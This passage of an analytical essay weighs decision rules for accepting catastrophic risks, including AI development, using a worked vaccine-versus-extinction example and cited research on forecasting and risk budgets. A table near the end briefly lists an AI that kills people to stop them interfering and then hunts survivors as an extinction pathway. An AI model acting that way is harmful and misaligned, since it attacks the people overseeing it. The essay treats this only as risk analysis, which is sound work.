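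Two people can agree completely about the technology, yet the one who accepts the first row should be willing to run a one-in-three risk of ending humanity for a fifty-fold increase in wealth, while the one who accepts the last row should stop after less than three years. If the risk were 2% a year, the right side would be 5, already below 6, so society should not start at all under any of these assumptions.

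Unlimited wealth does not necessarily change the answer. If γ is 2, wellbeing can rise at most a sixth above its present level, so even infinite consumption would justify a single gamble only if the chance of extinction were at most one in seven (14%). If γ is 3, the limit is about 8%. If γ is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt that γ is 1.

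Jones found that society should accept much larger risks if AI also saves lives, because the possible deaths are then weighed against lives saved. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years at today's level of consumption, someone who valued each year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for the extra years, whatever the value of γ.

The model clarifies the disagreement, but it describes a much easier decision than the real one. It assumes a single decision-maker who knows the yearly risk, can safely stop, and weighs all the gains against all the losses. A company that goes ahead keeps part of the profits, while nearly all the people who could die are outsiders, so it has a reason to continue beyond the point where society should stop under the model. Jones's simplest version also leaves out future generations. Counting them would usually make extinction a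 greater loss and lower the acceptable risk.

### Bostrom on waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) considers the question mainly from the standpoint of people alive now. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive now will eventually die, but a superintelligence that people controlled might cure ageing and most diseases.

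Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If they could keep the death rate of a healthy young adult indefinitely, they might live for about 1,400 years. Superintelligence would then increase their life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. On these figures the gamble is worthwhile for any p below 97%.

That compares building superintelligence with never building it. Waiting is another option and could make the technology safer, but the roughly 60 million people who die each year, 0.75% of the population, would miss the benefits. By this simplified calculation, if the present risk is 10%, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Early safety research might easily achieve this, but further delay would be harder to justify once progress slowed. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology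 is nearly ready and then pausing briefly, since researchers can learn most when they have the actual system to test. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. A person who would value a greatly extended life only twice as much as a normal one should refuse any risk above 50%. Ordinary medical research may also lengthen lives, so going without superintelligence may be less bleak than the comparison with a fatal illness suggests.

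Leaving out future generations, which Bostrom did deliberately as one perspective among several, matters even more. If the 10^16 future lives in his earlier estimate count, lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point saves 10^14 expected lives, while a year's delay loses 60 million. On that view, humanity should wait for as long as waiting makes the technology noticeably safer.

The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A surgeon who operates on someone who has refused commits a crime, even if the odds of success are good. A company that builds superintelligence would impose its risk on eight billion people, including those who would rather keep their remaining 40 years.

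## Rules for deciding which catastrophic risks to take

The acceptable level of AI risk depends on how much an analyst values wealth, long life and people not yet born. A simpler, hypothetical choice makes it easier to see what each decision rule assumes. Suppose a government can fund a vaccine programme that will save a million lives over ten years, but the programme has a 1-in-100,000 chance of releasing an engineered virus that kills everyone. If the government refuses, the million people die.

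With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme would cause 82,000 expected deaths, about a twelfth of the number of lives it would save. For most of this section, we assume that everyone agrees on these figures and disagrees only about what to do.

### Expected value and future people

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If only people now alive count, the programme saves 918,000 lives on balance, so the government should fund it. That recommendation would stay the same for any extinction risk below 1 in 8,200.

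Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If it would eliminate 100 billion present and future lives, the programme's expected loss would equal the one million lives it saves, because 100 billion × 1/100,000 is one million. With Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, the expected loss is 100,000 times the number of lives saved, so the government should refuse.

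Some philosophers leave future people out of this calculation. They argue that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist lose nothing. But the same reasoning seems to imply that creating people whose lives will be miserable isn't wrong, since not existing would not have been better for them either. Almost nobody accepts that, so defenders of this view usually have to add an exception.

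Another approach counts future people but gives them less weight the later they live. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued forever and each year counted 1% less than the one before, all future births would count as much as 13 billion present lives. Adding the 8 billion people alive today brings the total at stake to about 21 billion, so the government should go ahead. At a rate of 0.1%, future births would count as much as 130 billion present lives, and the government should refuse. Economists often use rates of several per cent, but many philosophers object to discounting lives merely because they come later. Even at 1%, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now.

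### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people acting out of impersonal concern for others should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, quotes his earlier advice that for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

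Under maxipok, the government should refuse to fund the vaccines even if they would save a billion people. The number of lives saved matters only if losing those lives would make an existential catastrophe more likely.

*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, Forethought, 2026) describes a case where following Maxipok leads to the worse choice. A world government could reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because it lowers the risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule relies on futures being either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, it also matters how good a surviving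 civilisation will be.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing the risk of extinction can be less valuable when that risk is high, because humanity then probably has a short future. Yet people who expect a high risk usually think that reducing it is enormously valuable.

Let each century of human life be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

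v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains v for this century and an expected v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

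fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth one century. The starting level doesn't matter because a pessimist, who sees more risk to remove, also expects a shorter future.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%. If an action could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value to someone who puts the risk at 20%.

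The vaccine programme adds to this century's risk, so its expected cost is v/r ÷ 100,000. Suppose that a century contains ten billion lives.

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected lives lost through the programme | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500,000 | go ahead |
| 10% | 1 million | either |
| 1% | 10 million | refuse |
| 0.1% | 100 million | refuse |

So someone who expects humanity to die out soon should accept the extra risk, while an optimist should refuse it.

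### The reply that the danger will pass

Pessimists often reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end once people learn to control new technologies. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. The second part is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

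| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk can therefore be extremely valuable if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so helping humanity survive the first century achieves little.

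Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less. In his model, the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. He also assumes that societies will spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could end the danger.

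These are good reasons not to count on safety, but a small chance of reaching it can change the decision about the vaccines. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the expected loss from the programme is about 80 million lives. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the expected loss is 500,000. Someone who gives the safer future a 1% chance, and a permanent 20% risk the other 99%, should expect a loss of about 1.3 million lives and refuse the programme. The break-even chance is about 0.6%, and Thorstad's arguments don't justify putting the chance of the safer future below that.

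### Cost–benefit analysis for people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. This gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

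They then list measures the United States could take, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures reduce each person's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
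- American agencies estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is equivalent to $7 million per life saved, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Counting the benefit as if it all came after ten years, with a discount rate of 7% a year, reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures still pass the test. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

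The reduction in risk is the weakest number, because nobody has measured it. They imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This states their judgement without giving evidence for it. But the measures would still break even with a reduction of 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the assumed risk.

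The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it does not depend on an estimate for an unprecedented disaster. One study estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from about 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out future generations. A government that treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming moral loss would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies for people who would never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit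 analysis would reduce existential risk nearly as much, and that governments could add shelters or similar projects when citizens are willing to pay for them.

The same method favours the vaccine programme if the government counts everyone's life equally, but it may not if the government counts only its own citizens. For the United States, a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction means about 3,300 expected deaths. If nearly all the million people saved were foreigners, an American agency that ignored them would reject the programme. An agency elsewhere that expected thousands of its own citizens to benefit might approve it and expose Americans to the same risk. Like Jones's model of AI and growth, the method treats extinction as a finite loss, so a large enough benefit can always justify some risk.

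### The dismal theorem

Cost–benefit analysis needs a finite expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this condition can fail, using global warming as his main example. The result became known as the dismal theorem.

An extra dollar matters more to people as they become poorer. On one common assumption, if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable, and at a hundredth it becomes 10,000 times as valuable. To work out how much society should save for a possible disaster, an economist multiplies the value of an extra dollar at each level of consumption by the probability of that level, then adds up the results.

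The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the answer depends on the tail of the distribution. As outcomes get worse, their probability quickly falls to almost zero if the tail is thin, but falls slowly if it is fat.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Thin-tailed chance | Value × chance | Fat-tailed chance | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
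| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 10^−12 | 0.01% | 123 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10^32 | 10^−24 | 0.004% | 3,900 |

An economist can ignore every row after the first with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each row adds more than the one before, and the total has no limit. The expected value of an extra dollar after the disaster is then infinite, so society should sacrifice almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

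Weitzman argued that the probability distributions of disasters outside past experience tend to have fat tails. Even if climate damage followed a thin-tailed distribution, scientists would have to use limited data to estimate how widely it varied. When they allow for the possibility that it varies more than the data suggest, their estimate of the probability of extreme outcomes rises sharply. More data improves estimates for ordinary outcomes but can never settle the probability of outcomes nobody has seen.

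To get a finite answer, he capped the loss using a value like the one agencies place on saving a life, but for civilisation or the natural world. The result depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe in a market.

His climate figures were much weaker than the theory. He combined 22 studies, allowed for gases released by thawing soil, and estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In 2021 the United Nations climate panel said that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, so his estimates now look too high.

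The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the kind of uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk. It requires, for example, that harm grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. But people accept small risks of death for modest amounts of money, so they do not treat their own death as an infinite loss. If society also treats extinction as a finite loss, however large, the expected harm is finite. Treating extinction as an infinite loss would bring back the problem with Schell's argument about nuclear war, in which every policy with some chance of extinction looks infinitely bad.

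Nordhaus's reply refutes the infinite result, but society can still face a very large finite loss from unlikely outcomes. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas about fat tails than to the technical details.

This kind of uncertainty could also reverse the decision about the vaccines, even if only living people count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safety estimate is badly wrong and the true risk of extinction is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in 100,000, or roughly 900,000 expected deaths, which nearly cancels the benefit. If the chance of such an error is 2%, the programme is expected to kill more people than it saves.

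### Worst-case and precautionary rules

Some rules do not need probabilities. One of them, "maximin", is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If refusing the vaccines can lead to nothing worse than a million deaths, the government should refuse them under maximin. But if a natural pandemic might destroy humanity without the vaccines, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if extinction is much more likely under one of them.

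The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower use of maximin in 2006. He would apply it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives, and consider only realistic outcomes. These conditions exclude the vaccine programme, because the probability is known and saving a million lives is an enormous gain. They fit the decision about mirror bacteria better, because nobody can calculate the chance of disaster and chemists can make mirror molecules without creating a living cell.

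Most versions of the precautionary principle call for action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that strong versions forbid every option. For example, a rule against doing anything that could cause mass deaths could stop a government from either funding a vaccine or withholding it. He thought people overlook this problem because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers of going without it. He still supported precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as decision-makers also considered what those precautions would cost.

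Real precautions can be dangerous too. *High risk, low reward* describes Ord's worry about technology for deflecting asteroids. The technology could save the Earth from an impact, but miners or armies might also use it to move asteroids, making a collision more likely.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel tried to avoid such contradictions. A version of the principle has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and how people should respond. It must also be consistent, meaning that it can't forbid the precaution it recommends. For example, suppose the government bans any project with a scientifically plausible path to extinction. It should then refuse the vaccines, unless refusing them has an equally plausible path to extinction. If both paths are plausible, the government has to compare their probabilities. Steel's test excludes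 incoherent rules, but it doesn't show how much harm a consistent precaution may cause.

### What precaution may cost

Munthe calls this harm the price of precaution. It includes the money spent on precautions, any new dangers the precautions create, and the benefits they prevent or delay. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) asks how high a price is reasonable when humanity might end. He argues that if no loss could be worse than extinction, it is hard to justify ever stopping the search for more information about the danger.

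Suppose the government postpones the vaccine programme to study the virus. If the million lives saved are spread evenly over ten years, each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths. Even a perfect study would prevent at most 82,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so a one-year delay would not be worth it. If we count 10^16 future lives, a perfect study would save 100 billion expected lives and justify a delay of up to a million years. Each possible existential risk could absorb all of humanity's resources this way, which is why Munthe compares it to a black hole.

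Munthe also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the claim that people should worship God because even a small chance of avoiding eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up in this life. A common objection to the wager is that different religions demand different things. Munthe thinks this objection applies to existential risks too, because people can imagine many disasters that call for different precautions. Ignoring poorly supported dangers would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence to collect before ignoring a danger.

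Munthe's first solution is to look for an option that is good enough. For instance, farmers might wait while scientists study a new crop that would reduce pesticide use, but once the scientists know enough for a responsible decision, further delay becomes much harder to justify. What counts as good enough cannot depend only on the available options. If it did, spending everything on prevention might look like the only acceptable option whenever extinction was a possible outcome. Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, though he does not say what it should be.

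His second solution is to set limits on the study before it starts. People are reluctant to begin a project with no end, and once they begin, they tend to find reasons to continue. A government could decide in advance to spend two years and a fixed sum studying the vaccines, then choose based on what it has learned. Munthe finds this slightly more promising, even though the exact limits would be partly arbitrary. Setting them early also prevents a sponsor from ending the study as soon as the results look favourable.

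### When caution favours extinction

Many people would rather have a certain benefit than a gamble with a slightly higher average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for this by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. For a gamble that gives a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, the value is

bad outcome + R(p) × (good outcome − bad outcome)

Ordinary expected value uses R(p) = p. A moderately cautious person might use R(p) = p^1.5, and would then value a 50% chance of saving 100 people about as much as saving 35 for certain.

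Caution of this strength has little effect on the vaccine decision if only living people count. It raises the weight of the extinction risk from 82,000 expected deaths to the equivalent of about 123,000, far below the million lives the vaccine would save. A person would refuse the vaccine only with an exponent above 12, which means preferring to save one person for certain over an even chance of saving 4,000.

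Including the distant future can have a much stranger effect. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, imagines that humanity has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1-in-10-million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. He also includes near-term extinction and a middling future, which is by far the most likely outcome.

Under ordinary expected value, the happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one, because it is 100 times as likely. With the exponent of 1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises to 15 in 100 million, nearly five times as much. Extinction prevents both, so Pettigrew concludes that a moderately cautious person who wants to maximise happiness should prefer to hasten a painless end to humanity.

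Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a mountaineer leading seven companions on one rope must choose between a dangerous climb to the summit and a safe descent. She cannot consult them, but she knows that five of the eight would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because people who risk harming others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. On this view, if most people are cautious, even a bold person choosing for humanity should choose cautiously.

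If Pettigrew is right, the chance of extinction becomes a reason to fund the vaccine programme. Most people would take this as a sign that something in the argument is wrong, and its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. A person with an exponent of 1.5 would again want to prevent extinction if the miserable future had a chance of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million. Pettigrew calculates that the same person would also want to prevent extinction if art, knowledge or other achievements made the happy future more than two and a half times as valuable. He does not claim to have proved that anyone should work towards extinction.

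The mountaineering example also gives a strong reason not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion. The leader turns back to protect her companions from a harm they might not have accepted, but someone who hastened extinction would inflict such a harm on everyone alive. Still, his argument shows that being averse to risk need not mean being averse to extinction. A cautious rule guards against the worst outcome, and people who believe that some futures would be worse than extinction may consider one of those the worst.

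### Fixed limits

A government can also set a maximum probability of extinction and consider benefits only for projects below it. A sponsor whose project exceeds that limit cannot win approval by promising to save ten million people instead of one million.

The decision still depends on whether the limit covers only each person's risk or also takes account of everyone dying together. Spread over ten years, the vaccine programme exposes each person to a risk of one in a million a year. This is at the edge of what British regulators call broadly acceptable, so under ALARP they would require few further reductions. But Kent's limit for destroying the Earth, which does take account of everyone dying together, is 10^−15 a year, a billion times lower than the programme's risk.

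| Rule | Fund the vaccines? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, living people only | yes | the chance of extinction is below 1 in 8,200 |
| Expected value, with future people | usually no | whether extinction costs more than 100 billion lives |
| Maxipok | no | whether refusing would create a greater existential risk |
| Cost–benefit analysis | usually yes | whose lives the government counts |
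| Maximin | no, or no answer | whether extinction could also follow a refusal |
| Gardiner's version | no answer | his conditions do not hold |
| Buchak's theory, living people only | yes | only extreme caution changes the answer |
| Buchak's theory with Pettigrew's futures | yes | how likely a long, miserable future is |
| British limit on individual risk | yes | each person's risk counts separately |
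| Kent's limit | no | expected deaths count |

Under a fixed risk limit of, say, one in a million, the government must refuse a project just above the limit even if it would save a billion lives, but may approve one just below it that would save nobody. Sponsors can also avoid the limit by dividing a project into ten parts that each fall under it, unless the limit applies to their combined risk.

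A limit on only the danger a project adds can increase the total risk by blocking projects that would reduce it. If the vaccines reduced the chance of extinction from natural pandemics by 2 in 100,000, funding them would make humanity safer despite their own risk of 1 in 100,000. The limit should therefore apply to the net change in risk. But the sponsor could then use a speculative benefit to justify a real danger, so claims that a project will reduce extinction risk need at least as much evidence as claims that it is safe.

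### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

With 10^16 future lives at stake, a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction has the same expected value as saving a million people for certain. Someone who strictly follows the rule of maximizing expected value should therefore let a million people die for a slightly better chance, even though nobody can tell whether the chance is really one in ten billion, a thousand times smaller, or zero.

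One rule is to ignore risks whose probability is below some level. But small risks add up, as when many AI companies each add a little, and if everyone ignores their own share, nobody deals with the total. Another rule is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Someone following this rule would hardly care whether a disaster killed ten billion people or ten trillion if both outcomes were near the cap.

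Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that this difficulty is very hard to escape. Suppose you can certainly save a million people, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten million instead. That looks like a good trade. You can then repeat it, each time reducing the chance of success by 1% of its current value and making the benefit ten times larger. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion. If you accept every trade, you have given up a million certain lives for a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. If you refuse at some point, you have turned down a tenfold gain to avoid a small loss of probability. The only other option is to say that every trade was an improvement but the last position is not better than the first. You would then have to reject the usual principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C.

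Decision-makers can avoid some extreme cases by requiring evidence for a mechanism, as with the colliders, but they must still address risks of one in 100,000 or one in a million, which ordinary safety rules already cover. A government can reasonably refuse to sacrifice a million people for a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving humanity and still take the risk from its own vaccine laboratory seriously.

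## What a working decision procedure has to contain

Real decisions are seldom like the vaccine example, in which one government chose between two options and everyone agreed on the figures. Experts dispute the probabilities, several laboratories or countries may be able to act on their own, and there are usually more than two options. A decision rule does not solve these problems, so a procedure for accepting or refusing catastrophic risks needs several other parts.

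### The action and its alternatives

A project can look good merely because its sponsor compares it with doing nothing. Suppose the government could use a weaker virus that saves 950,000 people instead of a million, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction instead of 1 in 100,000. If only living people count, the original programme saves 918,000 lives on balance, far better than refusing, but the weaker virus saves about 942,000.

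Doing nothing has risks too. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND prepared for the US government, uses "net risk" to mean the danger that remains after allowing for a technology's benefits and any safeguards. The idea suits AI better than asteroids, which offer no benefits to weigh. But a single net figure may not show who benefits. An AI company's shareholder and someone who never uses AI may face the same chance of dying from it, even though only the shareholder makes money from it.

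Whoever lists the options strongly influences the decision, because a sponsor can leave out the safer version or exaggerate the dangers of waiting. Someone with no stake in the project should write the list and include a delay, a smaller version of the project and the safest known way to get the same benefit. People could keep adding options indefinitely, so the list needs a deadline, like the limits Munthe proposed for studying a danger.

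### How harm would start, grow and reach everyone

A probability of extinction is easier to check if it comes with an account of how the extinction would happen. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. A danger has to get past all three to end humanity, so its probability of doing so is

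p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

The low estimate for flu laboratories was a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection per laboratory-year and a 5% chance that the infection would spread worldwide. If such a pandemic had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, a figure invented for this example, the extinction risk would be one in 100 million per laboratory-year. Halving any of these three probabilities halves the risk. Reducing the chance of infection from 0.2% to 0.1% therefore cuts the risk by 50%, while reducing the chance of spread from 5% to 4.9% cuts it by only 2%, although both are reductions of 0.1 percentage points.

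The table restates in plain words five examples that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify.

| Danger | How it starts | How it grows | How it could end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | naturally | it is global from the start | dust blocks sunlight and crops fail |
| Engineered virus | terrorists release it | it spreads from person to person | people carry it everywhere they live |
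| Nuclear war after a false alarm | by accident | a few people can launch many weapons | nuclear winter makes farming impossible |
| Conventional war that turns nuclear | through conflict | as above | civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| AI that kills people to stop them interfering | nobody foresees it | its abilities improve suddenly | it seeks out survivors |

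Each account suggests where to spend money. Nobody can contain a large asteroid impact, so it makes sense to focus on deflecting asteroids and storing food. An epidemic gives people time to respond, and an early response does much more good than a late one. When all three layers can be improved, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

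The multiplication is correct only if g and e are estimated for a world in which the earlier defences have failed. An analyst who estimates each factor as if the rest of the world were working normally makes the same mistake as one who treats two generators in the path of the same flood as independent. A nuclear war, for example, would destroy the hospitals and governments needed to contain a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that disasters can combine in this way, but they leave interactions between the layers out of their analysis. They also cover only extinction, so a permanent dictatorship needs a separate analysis.

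### When experts disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters and paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports these median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
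|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds during four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, which fits this explanation.

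The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another wanted live conversations instead of written threads. A reader quoted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. The expert median may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part.

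By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

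This is some evidence for the experts' view of AI, because fast progress is one step in most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. But it is little evidence about the later steps. Both groups also expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and they were about equally accurate overall. Accurate near-term forecasters were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones.

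The format of a question can change the answer. A reader of the announcement cited a public survey in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this. A procedure should therefore ask for important estimates as both odds and percentages.

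AI researchers' views are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to study it.

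A procedure can use such estimates without requiring people to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which experts first estimate each number alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss the largest disagreements and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. Working alone at first makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway everyone, and the written reasons help others see why the experts disagree.

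The way the organisers combine the answers can change the result. If nine experts put a risk at zero and one puts it at 10%, the median is zero and the average is 1%. The worried expert's answer has no effect on the median but entirely determines the average. It is safer to report both, along with the range, and then ask whether the disagreement changes the decision. Suppose a measure would remove a hundredth of the total extinction risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save about 4.9 million expected lives on the experts' figure and 820,000 on the superforecasters'. Both groups could support it if it were cheap enough.

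When the disagreement does change the decision, someone has to decide in advance which side must prove its case. Those who want to go ahead should have to prove theirs if the danger is irreversible and threatens people who have not agreed to it, but only if there is independent support for the mechanism behind the feared harm.

### One risk budget for everyone

If a hundred independent projects each have a one-in-10,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one does is

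1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%

If 100 independent projects each carry a risk of just under one in 10,000 a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 9.5%. A rule that allows any project with a risk below one in 10,000 a year would approve all of them. To keep the total risk to one in 10,000 a year, someone would have to limit each project to about one in a million a year.

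The budget also has to cover future years. A constant limit of one in 10,000 a year allows about a 1% risk of extinction per century, but 63% over 10,000 years. If the limit started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total risk could never exceed 2%.

Governments already share out limits of this kind for pollution. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 caps the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods, so if one industry emits more than planned, others have to emit less. Extinction risk would be harder to share out, because nobody can measure it as directly as a government can measure fuel use. And while a government has authority over the companies that burn fuel, no world authority could divide extinction risk among countries.

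A budget would also tempt every sponsor to submit a low estimate. Estimates in the dispute over flu laboratories differed by many orders of magnitude, which shows how far a sponsor could understate a risk. One body should therefore assess all the projects by the same method and, for each, deduct from the budget the highest risk that the evidence cannot rule out. A sponsor could then reduce its deduction by producing better evidence. A project that fits within the budget should still have to reduce its risk as far as is reasonable, as under ALARP, or sponsors will treat the limit as an allowance to use up.

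### When anyone can go ahead alone

Suppose five laboratories could each create a dangerous organism, and creating it would be a mistake. Each laboratory wants to do good but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the work is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

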